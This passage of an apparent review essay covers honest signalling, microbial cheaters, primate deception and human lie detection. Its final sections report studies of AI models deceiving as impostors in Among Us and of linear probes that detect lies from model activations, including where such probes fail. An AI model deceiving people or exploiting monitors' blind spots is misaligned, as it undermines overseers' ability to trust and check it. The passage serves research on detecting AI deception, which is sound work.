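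The effect on receivers was modest, however. Even in the last rounds of the games that favoured honesty, only about 65 per cent of high-quality senders used the high symbol, while more than 90 per cent of low-quality senders used the low one. Players also changed roles from round to round, so senders had some reason to keep the symbols truthful because they would soon be receivers. Számadó and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the partial honesty in the second row, where no sender should have used the high symbol because it cost more than the prize was worth.

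The test also varied the price paid by high-quality senders by only 200 forints, one sixth of the prize, but the extra cost of the high symbol by up to 1,500. The smaller change was less likely to show an effect. And the researchers took the handicap principle to predict honesty even in a game where either symbol cost high-quality senders 100 forints and low-quality senders nothing. Few who accept Grafen's model would predict that, because the model requires a stronger signal to cost low-quality senders more.

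### What defenders of costly signalling can still claim

*Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Carl Bergstrom and two colleagues, is the best reply to the critics, and it accepts their mathematics. It distinguishes the handicap principle, which says that every honest signal must be costly, from the handicap hypothesis, which says that signals can be honest because they cost dishonest senders more. The four agree that the principle is false, but they think the hypothesis survives because cost-free and costly signals are honest for the same reason. In a 2001 paper with Számadó and Michael Lachmann, Bergstrom had already shown how honest signals could be cost-free.

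On this account, whether honest senders bear a cost depends on whether the cost rises abruptly or smoothly. A fine for a false statement rises abruptly, from zero for anyone who tells the truth to the full amount for anyone who lies. The burden of a tail presumably rises smoothly with its length, with no jump at the point where the tail begins to exaggerate its owner's quality. If the burden deters weak males from growing long tails, strong males will have to carry some of it too. Handicaps in the old sense may therefore be common among ornaments, even though honesty does not generally require them.

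Chisausky and colleagues extend the argument to signals that supposedly cannot be faked. The pitch of a red deer stag's roar depends on the length of his neck, which usually increases with body size. A stag could in principle grow a longer neck without becoming a better fighter, but they think the neck would probably harm him more than the deception would help him. A signal that is truly impossible to fake is then the extreme case in which *d* has no upper limit.

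Számadó and colleagues reply that the word "cost" leaves out the benefits, which matter as much, and keeps a discredited principle in circulation. This part of the dispute is mostly about terminology. The question with practical consequences is how large the costs to honest animals actually are, and the evidence on this is less favourable to the defenders. Two studies found that the peacock's train, Zahavi's own example, does not hinder its movement. In many species, males with larger ornaments also live longer, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because males in good condition may be able to both grow a large ornament and live a long time.

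Measurements of honest senders can also settle only part of the question, because the condition for honesty depends on *d*, the cost to a weak animal of giving a strong animal's signal. If the system works, weak animals rarely give that signal, so researchers have to create dishonest signallers to measure *d*.

### Receivers that punish

Several experiments have studied how animals respond to misleading signals by altering an animal's appearance. The Princess of Burundi, a cichlid fish, has facial stripes whose shade changes with its readiness to fight. In 2017 Bachmann and colleagues reported an experiment in which they darkened the stripes of some fish, and concluded that retaliation by receivers keeps the signal honest. In 2016 Ligon and McGraw reported a similar experiment with male veiled chameleons, which change colour during contests. Males whose altered colours did not match their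 behaviour received more physical aggression than males whose colours did.

Paper wasps carry a more permanent signal in their facial markings. In *Polistes dominulus*, wasps whose dark markings are more broken fight better. Chisausky and colleagues describe work by Elizabeth Tibbetts and others in which wasps with broken markings but little fighting ability met more aggression from other wasps. The markings probably take very few resources to produce. A weak wasp could grow them, but the aggression it would face seems to prevent this.

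These signals are close to the second row of the first table, with a low *h* and a high *d*, except that receivers impose the cost. If being believed is worth 10 and a punished liar loses 50, lying brings a net loss on average once receivers punish more than one lie in five, even if the liar keeps what it gained. A heavier punishment deters lying at a lower detection rate. The extra aggression towards chameleons and wasps with misleading signals is evidence that false signals cost more than true ones. It does not show that the cost of a false signal exceeds its benefit, because bites received and contests won are in different units.

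Punishment reduces the burden of signalling on honest senders partly by shifting it to receivers, who have to find and fight the liars. A receiver that attacks a false signaller may get hurt, and other receivers benefit from the deterrence without sharing the risk. Chisausky and colleagues mention that a receiver can punish a liar less dangerously by ignoring its later signals. This works only if the two meet again and the receiver recognises the sender.

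### Free messages

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, whether it is true or false. Both *h* and *d* are then zero, so no value of B can lie between them. The wasps' signals are different because only the honest ones are free.

Free messages can still be informative if the sender does not want to mislead. Two people trying to meet, for example, have no reason to lie about where they are. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled cases between shared interests and outright conflict. They found that free messages, known as cheap talk, can be informative as long as the sender and receiver have similar preferences. Számadó and colleagues cite this model as the starting point for later work.

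For example, a mechanic knows how many hours of work a car needs, but its owner knows only that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The owner wants to pay for exactly the hours needed, while the mechanic wants to sell 10 more. Each is worse off the further the number of hours sold is from the number they want. The owner cannot trust an exact figure, because a mechanic who expected to be believed would add 10 hours to the true number.

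A vaguer statement can be trusted. Suppose the mechanic says only whether the job is small (under 30 hours) or large, and the owner pays for the middle of that range, which is 15 hours for a small job and 65 for a large one. If the car needs exactly 30 hours, the mechanic would like to sell 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the car needs less, saying "small" gets the mechanic closer to the preferred figure, and if it needs more, saying "large" does. The mechanic therefore has no reason to lie, and the owner learns something, though less than the mechanic knows.

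As the mechanic's interests move away from the owner's, fewer jobs can credibly be called "small". If the mechanic prefers 20 extra hours, the dividing line falls to 10 hours, and "small" is believable only for jobs below it. At 25 extra hours or more, the line disappears and the owner learns nothing from what the mechanic says about the job. A guarantee or an independent inspection could restore trust, but it would do so by making false statements costly to the mechanic.

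The product descriptions in Tang and colleagues' AI tool market were cheap talk. Sellers faced no penalty for false claims, and each wanted buyers to pick its tool whether or not the tool was any good. In theory, such descriptions should have given buyers no useful information, yet with four of the five models they stayed accurate enough for buyers to keep choosing well. The students in Budapest were also somewhat more truthful than their payoffs gave them reason to be. It is unclear how long such habits would last under competition, since senders would face no penalty for giving them up.

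## How do cheaters and cooperators persist side by side?

A cheater benefits from others' cooperation without contributing its share. It may do this without misleading anyone, so cheating overlaps with deception but is not the same thing. Microbes are useful for studying what happens to cooperation when nothing penalises an individual for giving it up. Yeast and bacteria divide many times a week, and researchers can delete one gene to make a cheating strain, mix it with the normal strain and count both a few days later.

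The benefit in these experiments is usually a public good, a substance that one cell makes and its neighbours can also use. *The Social Lives of Microbes* (West, Diggle and colleagues, 2007) lists many examples, including digestive enzymes, molecules that capture iron and the slime that holds bacterial colonies together. Cells spend energy to make these substances, and cheaters can benefit without making any. Cheaters should therefore spread until no cells make the good, but in many experiments this does not happen.

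### Yeast that share their sugar

Baker's yeast grows best on simple sugars such as glucose. To grow well on sucrose, it must first split it with an enzyme called invertase, which a cell can make only if it has a working copy of the gene SUC2. The splitting happens outside the cell's inner membrane, so most of the glucose drifts away. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, found that the cell that made the enzyme keeps only about 1 per cent of the glucose.

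They then mixed normal yeast with a strain that lacked the gene, in liquid where every cell had access to the same sugar. A few cheaters added to a culture of cooperators increased their share, and under a wide range of conditions, so did a few cooperators added to a culture of cheaters. Most cultures therefore settled at a mixture of the two.

Cooperators can come back because they keep 1 per cent of the glucose they produce. Suppose that each cell in a culture of cooperators gets 100 units of glucose. A lone cheater among them gets 99 and saves the energy needed to make the enzyme. Yeast growth levels off when glucose is plentiful, so the missing unit hardly matters and the cheater grows faster. In a culture of cheaters, a lone cooperator keeps 1 unit while its neighbours get almost none. When glucose is that scarce, a single unit makes a large difference to growth, so the cooperator grows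 faster.

Normal yeast also adjusts to its neighbours, making much less invertase when glucose is abundant. In practice, it therefore bears the burden of making the enzyme mainly when cheaters are common. This is the "facultative cheating" in the paper's title.

### The snowdrift game

Game theorists call this kind of contest the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as the Hawk–Dove game. Snow blocks the road in front of two drivers, and each can shovel or stay in the car. Getting home is worth *b* to each driver, and clearing the snow costs *c*, which they split if both shovel. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives the payoffs below. The last column, added here, shows their values when *b* = 4 and *c* = 2.

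| Driver's choice | Other driver's choice | Payoff | With *b* = 4, *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shovels | Shovels | *b* − *c*/2 | 3 |
| Shovels | Stays in the car | *b* − *c* | 2 |
| Stays in the car | Shovels | *b* | 4 |
| Stays in the car | Stays in the car | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is the opposite of the other driver's. Now suppose that a large population meets in random pairs and a share *x* of them cooperate by shovelling. On average a cooperator earns *x*(*b* − *c*/2) + (1 − *x*)(*b* − *c*), and a cheater earns *xb*. The cooperator's advantage is the difference between the two:

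(*b* − *c*) − *x*(*b* − *c*/2)

This is positive when cooperators are rare and shrinks as they become common. It reaches zero at

*x* = (*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*/2)

With *b* = 4 and *c* = 2, cooperators settle at two thirds of the population. Cheaters earn more than cooperators when the cooperators' share is above that level and less when it is below, so the share returns to two thirds. At that point everyone earns about 2.67 on average, less than the 3 they would earn if they all shovelled.

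The balance depends on *c* being smaller than *b*. If clearing the snow costs 6 and getting home is worth 4, a driver who shovels alone ends up with −2, which is worse than staying stuck. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperators die out in a well-mixed population, as *Snowdrift game induces pattern formation in systems of self-propelled particles* (2021) also notes. Gore and colleagues could likewise change the outcome of their yeast contests by altering the cost of cooperation or the amount of glucose in the liquid.

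The formula shows why a mixture can be stable, but it does not predict the proportions in a flask. In *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics* (Sanchez and Gore, 2013), similar yeast strains competed and cooperators settled at only about 9 per cent. The two-player formula gives that figure only if *c* is about 95 per cent of *b*. One reason for the gap is probably that a yeast cell shares its sugar with thousands of others, so only the tiny part it keeps affects selection.

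### Cheaters and population collapse

A yeast culture with only 9 per cent cooperators can look healthy. Sanchez and Gore started sixty cultures at different densities and with different shares of cooperators, and diluted them 667-fold into fresh liquid every day. The mixed cultures that survived grew almost as dense as cultures of cooperators alone. *The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010) reports another experiment, in which a mixture of cheaters and cooperators produced more cells than cooperators did alone.

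Cheaters left Sanchez and Gore's cultures less able to survive stress. For one day, the researchers diluted six cultures of pure cooperators and six mixed cultures 32,000-fold instead of 667-fold. All the pure cultures recovered, and all the mixed ones died out because the few cooperators left in them could not make enough glucose to restart growth. A milder but lasting increase in the daily dilution, to 1,739-fold, killed five of six mixed cultures when it was made at once. When it was made in two steps, all six survived because cooperators had time to become more common.

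Selection did not prevent the collapses, because changing the proportions of the two types does not help when both are dying. In cultures that started at too low a density to recover, the share of cooperators rose each day while the population shrank to zero.

In the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, cheaters can cause a population to collapse. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority become spores, which can survive starvation, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants form few spores on their own but produce more than their share when mixed with normal cells. In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) put mixtures of normal cells and various cheaters through repeated cycles of starvation, germination and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted at high frequency without much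 effect on the total population. Others caused crashes, after which the cheaters sometimes vanished and the normal cells survived. In some mixtures both died out.

An invented example shows how a winning strain can destroy its own population. Suppose that 5 per cent of normal cells become spores in a group without cheaters, that this rate falls in proportion as cheaters replace normal cells, and that cheaters always form spores at twice the normal cells' rate. If cheaters start at 10 per cent of the population, they make up about 93 per cent after seven rounds of starvation, and 0.64 per cent of all cells become spores in the next round. If the survivors can multiply at most a hundredfold before the next famine, the population shrinks. The cheaters' share keeps growing because they still form spores at twice the normal cells' rate, until too few cooperators remain to support them.

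Yeast cooperators persist alongside cheaters because they outgrow them when cooperators are rare. The *Myxococcus* cooperators in the example have no such advantage at any frequency.

### What protects cooperators

Living mostly among their own kind can protect cooperators. Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling tested this in 2004 with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can infect people. It releases siderophores, molecules that capture iron for cells to take up. West and colleagues report that, when the strains were grown separately in iron-poor conditions, siderophore producers did better than a mutant that made none. In iron-rich conditions the mutant did better, which showed that making siderophores was a burden. In mixed cultures the mutant increased because it could use the producers' siderophores without that burden.

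The researchers then grew the bacteria in many small groups, each founded by one clone (the descendants of a single cell) or two. Producers outcompeted the mutants only when the bacteria within each group were closely related. In a group descended from one producer, the captured iron goes to other producers, while a group of non-producers has no captured iron to use.

A model by Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007), in *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation*, can be used to calculate how much grouping cooperators need to persist. In their illustration, making the public good halves a cell's growth, which is otherwise proportional to the amount of the good within reach. The share of this good that comes from the cell's own type is *r*, and the rest comes from the population at large. If *p* is the share of cheaters, a cheater grows in proportion to (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*) and a cooperator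 in proportion to ½[*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)]. When *r* is 0, cheaters always grow twice as fast as cooperators and take over. When *r* is one quarter, the two types grow equally fast when two thirds of the population are cheaters, so they coexist. When *r* is one half or more, cheaters never grow faster than cooperators.

Ross-Gillespie and colleagues also grew three pairs of *Pseudomonas* strains in shaken flasks, which kept the cells well mixed, and found that a cheater's advantage over producers was smaller when cheaters were more common at the start. The mixed cultures also grew less, which gave the cheaters fewer divisions in which to pull ahead. If cheaters multiply 10 per cent faster, their number relative to cooperators doubles over ten cooperator doublings but rises only about 15 per cent over two. Reduced growth therefore slows a takeover but does not reverse it. For the two types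 to coexist, the cheaters' advantage has to disappear at some frequency, as it does in the snowdrift game.

Population density affects how often cheaters meet cooperators. Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, used a yeast whose cooperators form clusters that sink quickly but grow slowly. Single-celled cheaters grow faster but sink well only if they stick to a cluster. Each day the researchers let the cells settle for seven minutes and kept only those at the bottom. The cheaters declined over fifteen days, and did so faster in thinner cultures, where they met fewer clusters. The long-term mixtures the researchers projected from these trends are uncertain because the experiment covered only about sixty generations.

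Cooperators can also keep more of the benefit for themselves. The yeast cell's 1 per cent is a small example. Many bacteria live in biofilms, layers of cells in a slime that slows the escape of useful molecules. *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems* (2025) reports that this can have a stabilising effect. In the bacterium *Burkholderia cenocepacia*, the genes are arranged so that a mutant that stops making the siderophore also loses much of its ability to absorb it. Sathe, Mathew and colleagues (2019) report in *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia* that such a mutant cannot exploit its neighbours.

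In natural *Pseudomonas* communities, a cell can absorb a siderophore only if it has the matching receptor. Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017), in *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, sampled bacteria from soil and ponds and found that producers release different types of siderophore, which protects them from non-producers that lack the right receptor. The non-producers carry genes for several receptors. Each side seems to be adapting to the other, though the samples could not show this happening over time.

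Finally, cooperators may harm cheaters directly, which biologists call policing. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes two cases. After long exposure to cheaters, a strain of *Myxococcus* evolved to suppress them, probably by releasing an inhibitor. Cooperative *Pseudomonas* produce cyanide, and only cooperators can make the enzyme that breaks it down, so they can punish cheaters without having to identify them.

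### Cleaner fish and their audience

Animals that can recognise and avoid one another have a further defence. The cleaner wrasse, a small coral reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish, called clients. It prefers the mucus that protects a client's skin, and it cheats by biting some off. Clients often jolt when bitten, and may then chase the cleaner or switch to another one.

Other clients may be watching a cleaner as it feeds. In experiments published in 2006, Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter found that clients spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating than near one whose behaviour they had not seen. Cleaners also learned to feed more cooperatively when their behaviour affected whether a watching client would approach. In 2011, Ana Pinto, Bshary, Grutter and a colleague reported that cleaners became more cooperative as soon as a bystander was present.

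Suppose a bite is worth 2 units of food to a cleaner fish, a visit from a new client is worth 10, and a new client that sees a bite leaves three times in ten. If one such client is watching, the cleaner gains 2 units by biting but loses 3 on average, so it does better not to bite. If nobody is watching, and the bitten client does not retaliate or stay away, the cleaner gains by biting. The same cleaner can therefore be honest at one time and cheat at another, and a reef can have both behaviours without any genetic difference between the fish. Among humans, reputation can have a similar effect.

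### Males that guard and males that sneak

In many species, some males compete for mates openly and others get around the competition. Among bluegill sunfish, a North American freshwater fish, large males build nests, attract females and guard the eggs. Small males, called sneakers, mature years earlier. They dart into a nest while a pair is spawning, release sperm and leave the owner to care for the young. Somewhat larger males, called satellites, mimic the colours and movements of females, and the owner may let them into the nest.

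These tactics balance because every egg has one father. Suppose that sneakers and satellites together fertilise a fifth of all eggs. If they make up a tenth of the males, each fathers on average more than twice as many young as a nest-owner. If they make up two fifths, each fathers well under half as many. The tactics do equally well when a fifth of males are sneakers or satellites. (The males have to be counted from birth, because a male that delays breeding for years is more likely to die before he breeds.) Real sneakers probably fertilise more eggs as their numbers rise, but as long as the total rises more slowly than their numbers, each sneaker still does better when sneakers are rare.

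Frequency dependence can also produce a cycle instead of a steady mixture. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described one in 1996 among the side-blotched lizards of California. Orange-throated males hold large territories and take females from blue-throated males. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep out yellow-throated males. Yellow-throated males resemble females and slip into the orange males' territories. Each type can spread when the type it beats is common, and its spread then helps the type that beats it.

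### Free-riding without deception

Most of the cheaters described here deceive nobody. They are free-riders, which take a benefit that others cannot or do not withhold. Yeast that makes no invertase, for example, uses the sugar its neighbours release without sending them any signal. Bacteria that use other cells' siderophores and sneaker males that rely on speed are also free-riders.

Many bacterial species release signalling molecules that build up as the population becomes denser, and the cells start costly cooperative work when the concentration is high enough. West and colleagues distinguish a "mute" cheater, which does not make the molecule but responds to it, from a "deaf" one, which does not respond. Neither sends a false message, but a cell would come closer to deception if it released extra molecules and its neighbours then worked as though the population were denser. West and colleagues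 caution that a response alone does not prove signalling, because the responding cell may be using another cell's by-product as a cue or being coerced.

Both animal cases involve deception. A satellite bluegill mimics a female, and the nest-owner responds as he would to a real one. A cleaner that bites a client breaks a bargain, but some cleaners also mislead clients beforehand, as a false advertisement would. Bshary reported in 2002 that certain cleaners gently stroked small clients with their fins while larger fish looked on, then bit the larger fish that came to be cleaned.

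Victims can defend themselves against free-riders and deceivers in different ways. Free-riders use up what cooperators supply, so cooperators are safer if they keep more of it, share it only with their own kind or poison the others. Deceivers depend on a response, so their victims, like a babbler that hears a drongo's alarm, must choose between responding to a signal that may be false and ignoring one that may be true. A nest-owning male fish can chase every sneaker he sees, but if he chased every fish that looked like a female, he would also lose real mates.

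## Does greater intelligence help deceivers or those who detect them?

A nest-owning fish with sharper eyes could chase off satellites and keep his real mates, at least until satellites evolved a better disguise. Greater intelligence could also help either side, because an animal that can work out what another will believe can better mislead it or detect its deception.

### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

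The psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten set out the best-known version of this idea in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which proposes that monkeys and apes evolved large brains mainly to deal with one another. An animal in a group gains by making allies and deceiving rivals, and its rivals gain by detecting the deception, so greater cunning in either makes cunning more useful to the other. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, who studied alarm calls in capuchin monkeys, stress the defensive half of the hypothesis, that the need to detect and counter deception drove the growth of primate brains.

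*Comparative tests of primate cognition* (Deaner, 2000) lists two rivals to the social explanation for primates' large brains. One is that primates needed them to keep track of food over a wide area, and its supporters found larger brains in species with larger home ranges or more fruit in their diet. The other is that primates needed them to extract food, for example from a shell or the ground. The evidence for the three explanations is hard to compare because some researchers measured the whole brain and others only the neocortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and planning. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) reports a more direct test, in which 96 lemurs from six species did social and nonsocial tasks. Those from species that live in larger groups did better only on the social tasks, which favours the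 social explanation, but social skill covers much more than deception.

Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, found that species with a larger neocortex deceived more often. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect. They used incidents that primatologists had noted over years of observation. According to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*, the sample had 18 species from all the major branches of the primates. Oesch (2016), in *Deception as a Derived Function of Language*, retells an incident of this kind, in which a chimpanzee heard a challenger coming up behind him and rearranged his lips to get rid of a fearful grin before he turned round.

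Byrne and Corp's result held after they corrected for the possibility that researchers record more tricks in the species they watch most. That correction doesn't remove every bias, though. An observer who expects cunning from a chimpanzee may see a trick in an act they would overlook in a lemur.

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, repeated Byrne and Corp's analysis with newer records and 24 species. They also scored each species from 0 to 3 for cooperation, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. More cooperative species deceived more often, whether or not the data included captive animals. Neocortex size no longer had a significant effect once the analysis included cooperation and the number of papers published on each species. This is weaker evidence against Byrne and Corp than it sounds,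 because the estimated effect for free-ranging animals was still positive but imprecise. It was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.63, so the true effect could easily be zero or quite large. When the data included captive animals, the estimate was close to zero.

McNally and Jackson call their result initial support because almost all the records are anecdotes. Both studies also use records of how often primates deceived, but nobody made a matching count of how often they detected deception. Even a firm link between brain size and deception would therefore not show whether larger brains helped deceivers or their victims more.

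### Arms races between senders and receivers

In papers published in 1978 and 1984, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described signalling as an arms race between manipulation and what they called mind-reading, which means predicting an animal's next act from what it does now. A dog about to bite pulls back its lips, if only to keep them clear of its teeth. Dogs that recognise this sign can retreat in time, but a dog can then drive them off by baring its teeth without intending to bite. Dogs that retreat from every snarl lose food unnecessarily, so selection favours dogs that are harder to scare, and then more convincing snarls. But the race can continue only while enough snarls are followed by bites, because dogs would otherwise learn to ignore them, an objection Oesch repeats.

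Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose asked in 2006 whether such a race could produce large brains. In their mathematical model, males invent social tricks and copy one another's to win mates, and genes set how many tricks a brain can hold and how easily it learns them. Very little happens for a long time because tricks are rare and simple. Then the number of tricks and the size of brains increase together in a runaway process that lasts some 10,000 to 20,000 generations, until the burden of a large brain stops it. The model supports the Machiavellian hypothesis as an account of how intelligence could grow, but all its males play the same role, so it cannot show whether deceivers or detectors benefit more.

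McNally and Jackson's model does separate the roles. Two animals meet repeatedly, and each can help the other at some cost to itself. Conditional cooperators help those that seem to help in return. Honest defectors never help and do nothing to hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but spend some effort on concealing the fact. With the values that McNally and Jackson use in their illustrations, help is worth 1.5 to the one that gets it and costs the helper 0.5. Conditional cooperators make mistakes, and help an open defector in a fifth of meetings. If concealment works with probability *q*, a deceiver gets help in a share of meetings equal to

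0.2 + 0.8*q*

Suppose that cooperators earn 1 from each other, and that a lone deceiver among them earns 1.5 when concealment works and 0.3 when it fails. Concealment also reduces the deceiver's payoff by 0.1 in both cases. The deceiver then earns an average of 1.16 if concealment works 80 per cent of the time, but only 0.8 if it works half the time. Deceivers spread only if concealment works more than two thirds of the time.

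If deceivers take over, they have nobody left to fool and concealment is wasted effort, so honest defectors do better and replace them. Deception persists in the model only if cooperators get better at spotting it as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson represent this by letting *q* fall from 1 towards 0 as the share of deceivers rises. With the numbers above, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers, each earning 0.35, whereas cooperators on their own would earn 1.

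In this model, cooperation creates selection for deception because cooperators choose whom to help. If they helped everyone, defectors would gain nothing by deceiving them. A cleverer deceiver raises *q* and a cleverer cooperator lowers it, so two species could differ greatly in intelligence yet have the same amount of successful deception.

### How well do receivers defend themselves?

The capuchin monkeys that often ignore alarms over contested food seem to do so without much insight. In the experiments that Wheeler and Hammerschmidt describe, listeners ran away less often than they did for the same calls elsewhere, but looked around about as often. Looking around takes little effort and, unlike running away, doesn't leave food for the caller.

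The two researchers then tested whether the monkeys could hear the difference between true and false alarms. They found at most slight differences in the recordings, and when they played the calls away from food, the monkeys reacted to false alarms as often as to true ones. The most likely cue is therefore the situation in which the monkeys hear the call. They may even ignore all kinds of signal while competing for food, in which case their caution did not arise as a defence against deception.

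David, Condon and colleagues (2011), in *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans*, classified players' falls in sixty televised football matches from six professional leagues. They counted 169 dives, in which a player faked the effect of a tackle, and 2,633 falls that a tackle had caused. Players dived at least twice as often in the zone nearest the opponents' goal as in any defensive zone, and more often when the score was level. Both patterns are consistent with players diving when they have most to gain, although there may be more dives at level scores simply because teams spend more time level.

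Better detection had a less clear effect. Referees were better at telling dives from tackles in the middle of the pitch, where they are usually closest to the play, but players did not dive significantly less there. Across the six leagues, players dived more where referees rewarded a larger share of dives. This may be because lenient referees encourage diving, or because players in some leagues are better actors. Referees gave free kicks for about a third of the 169 dives and punished none of them. A failed dive near the opponents' goal therefore lost the player very little, so diving there would have been worth trying even if referees had been quite good at detecting it.

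People are poor at detecting lies when they have only a speaker's words and manner to go on. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and over 24,000 judges. They found that people without training or aids classified 54 per cent of statements correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies.

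Because people are so poor at judging who is lying, it is sensible to believe others by default. *An Examination of the Motives for Attributing and Interpreting Deception* describes this "truth bias" as adaptive, though it leaves people open to an occasional lie. If one statement in twenty is a lie, someone who believes everything is right 95 per cent of the time. Someone who judges each statement at Bond and DePaulo's accuracy rates is right about 60 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent of their accusations are correct. The survey of over 1,000 Americans that Oesch cites found an average of fewer than two lies a day, with half of all lies coming from 5 per cent of the people, so remembering who has lied before may well be more useful than studying faces.

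Warning people about possible deception also makes them harder to mislead. Pisanski and Reby (2021), in *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*, recorded men and women trying to sound larger or smaller than they were. Listeners who had not been warned overestimated the height of speakers trying to sound larger by an average of 3.4 centimetres for men and 1.9 for women. When the same listeners were later asked whether each voice was natural, exaggerated or made to sound smaller, they were right 51 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. They therefore had some ability to detect the trick, but had not been prompted to use it when estimating height. A second group considered each voice's honesty just before estimating height, and their errors were about half as large.

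### Does self-deception help people deceive?

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. As McNally and Jackson summarise the reasoning, deliberate lying takes mental effort, which can produce signs such as nervousness. A person who believes the falsehood has nothing to conceal and so gives no such signs. If the falsehood is discovered, others may also treat it as an honest mistake and punish it less.

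Self-deception may do little to help liars, because ordinary liars already escape detection about half the time. In 2011 Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel replied that laboratory studies understate how well people detect lies, because they mostly use strangers who have little at stake and cannot question each other. False beliefs can also harm the people who hold them. A man who wrongly thinks he is strong may impress his rivals, but he will also start fights that he loses. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen has argued that self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind and did not evolve for any purpose of its own.

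The best experimental support for the idea that people deceive themselves to persuade others comes from the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele. In 2019 they reported that people privately became more overconfident about how they had done on a test when they learned they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. They also found that feedback that happened to raise people's confidence made them more persuasive. This is good evidence that people's beliefs can shift in a direction that helps them persuade, but much weaker evidence that selection favoured self-deception for that reason. Self-deception also works only on listeners who judge by the speaker's manner, because a listener who checks the claim against a record will find it false whether or not the speaker believes it.

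### AI models as deceivers and detectors

Researchers can have the same AI model play both deceiver and detector, which is not possible with the primate records. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) did this in *Among Us*, using a text version of a popular video game. Five crewmates on a spaceship have tasks to finish, and two impostors try to kill them without being noticed. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, everyone talks for three rounds and then votes to eject a suspect. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or ejecting both impostors, and the impostors win by killing enough of the crew or lasting 50 steps. The prompts gave only the rules and no advice on how to deceive.

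Eighteen models that were popular in April 2025 played 2,054 games. Each model got one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Under this system, which chess also uses, a player rated 200 points above its opponents should win about 76 per cent of the time. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did much better than others as impostors. As crewmates, smaller and simpler models did about as well as the strongest ones. Newer models tended to be better impostors but not better crewmates.

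On these scores, capability helped deceivers more, but the design of the game probably explains a good part of the difference. Crewmates can win by finishing tasks without detecting anyone, so the "detection" rating partly measures how well they complete tasks. There are also only two impostors but five crewmates. If a side is about as strong as the average of its members, the same improvement in one player's skill strengthens the impostors two and a half times as much as the crew, which makes differences between crewmates harder to see.

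That dilution cannot explain everything, because it could hide a large model's advantage as a crewmate but could not make a large model do worse than a small one. In 400 separate games between two models, the larger one, Llama 3.3, won more often as impostor, and the smaller one, Phi-4, won more often as crewmate.

The impostor rating, too, measures more than lying. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed the discussions in 1,100 games of Among Us between AI agents. Impostors mostly equivocated and seldom lied outright. They deceived more under social pressure, but this rarely improved their chances of winning. If this also held in the earlier games, the stronger models may have won as impostors largely because they planned their movements and killings better. *Lies We Can See* (2026) introduces a Minecraft version of the game, in which agents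 see the world as images and can mislead others through actions as well as words.

*WOLF* (2025) reviews several other games in which models similarly lied well but were easily deceived. It notes that most scored only wins and eliminations, without recording which statements were lies or which lies other players caught. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) observes that ratings from games between models also don't compare them with people. It cites a study in which a language model read transcripts of people playing Mafia, a similar game, and identified the mafia members significantly more often than chance. All of these games require some players to deceive, unlike the bidding for projects in *Evolving Deception*, so they measure how well a model can deceive but provide little evidence of how often it would choose to.

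### Detectors that look inside the model

A crewmate has to judge an impostor by its words and visible actions. A model's developer, or anyone who has downloaded the model, can also examine the numbers it computes while it writes. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used these numbers to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn which patterns go with honest text and which with dishonest text. They trained one probe on contrasting examples from outside the game and tested it on play by Phi-4. Given one deceptive output and one honest one, the probe scored the deceptive one higher 99 per cent of the time. For outright lies, the figure was 94 per cent.

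These figures are far better than the 54 per cent that people manage, but they come from a different test. Almost all the deception in the game comes from impostors, and the model's instructions tell it which role it has, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise an impostor's situation rather than deception. It also reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". Probes trained in this way could not pick out wrong answers to factual questions, probably because the model was not trying to mislead anyone when it gave them.

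That last failure matters for deception in the functional sense. If training on sales has taught a model to invent product features, and the model does not internally represent those claims as false, a probe for dishonesty may miss them. The model would then resemble Trivers's self-deceiver, and the surest way to catch it would be to check its claims against the product.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes on a wider range of models. Its data include 6,464 statements from Among Us meetings, and another model labelled each one by comparing it with what the player knew. The researchers excluded statements that misled without saying anything false, which makes the labels more reliable but omits the equivocation that Milkowski found to be the impostors' usual method. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers produced all 1,616 crewmate lies by instructing a model to assert a particular falsehood.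 These lies may look different inside a model from those it tells without being instructed to.

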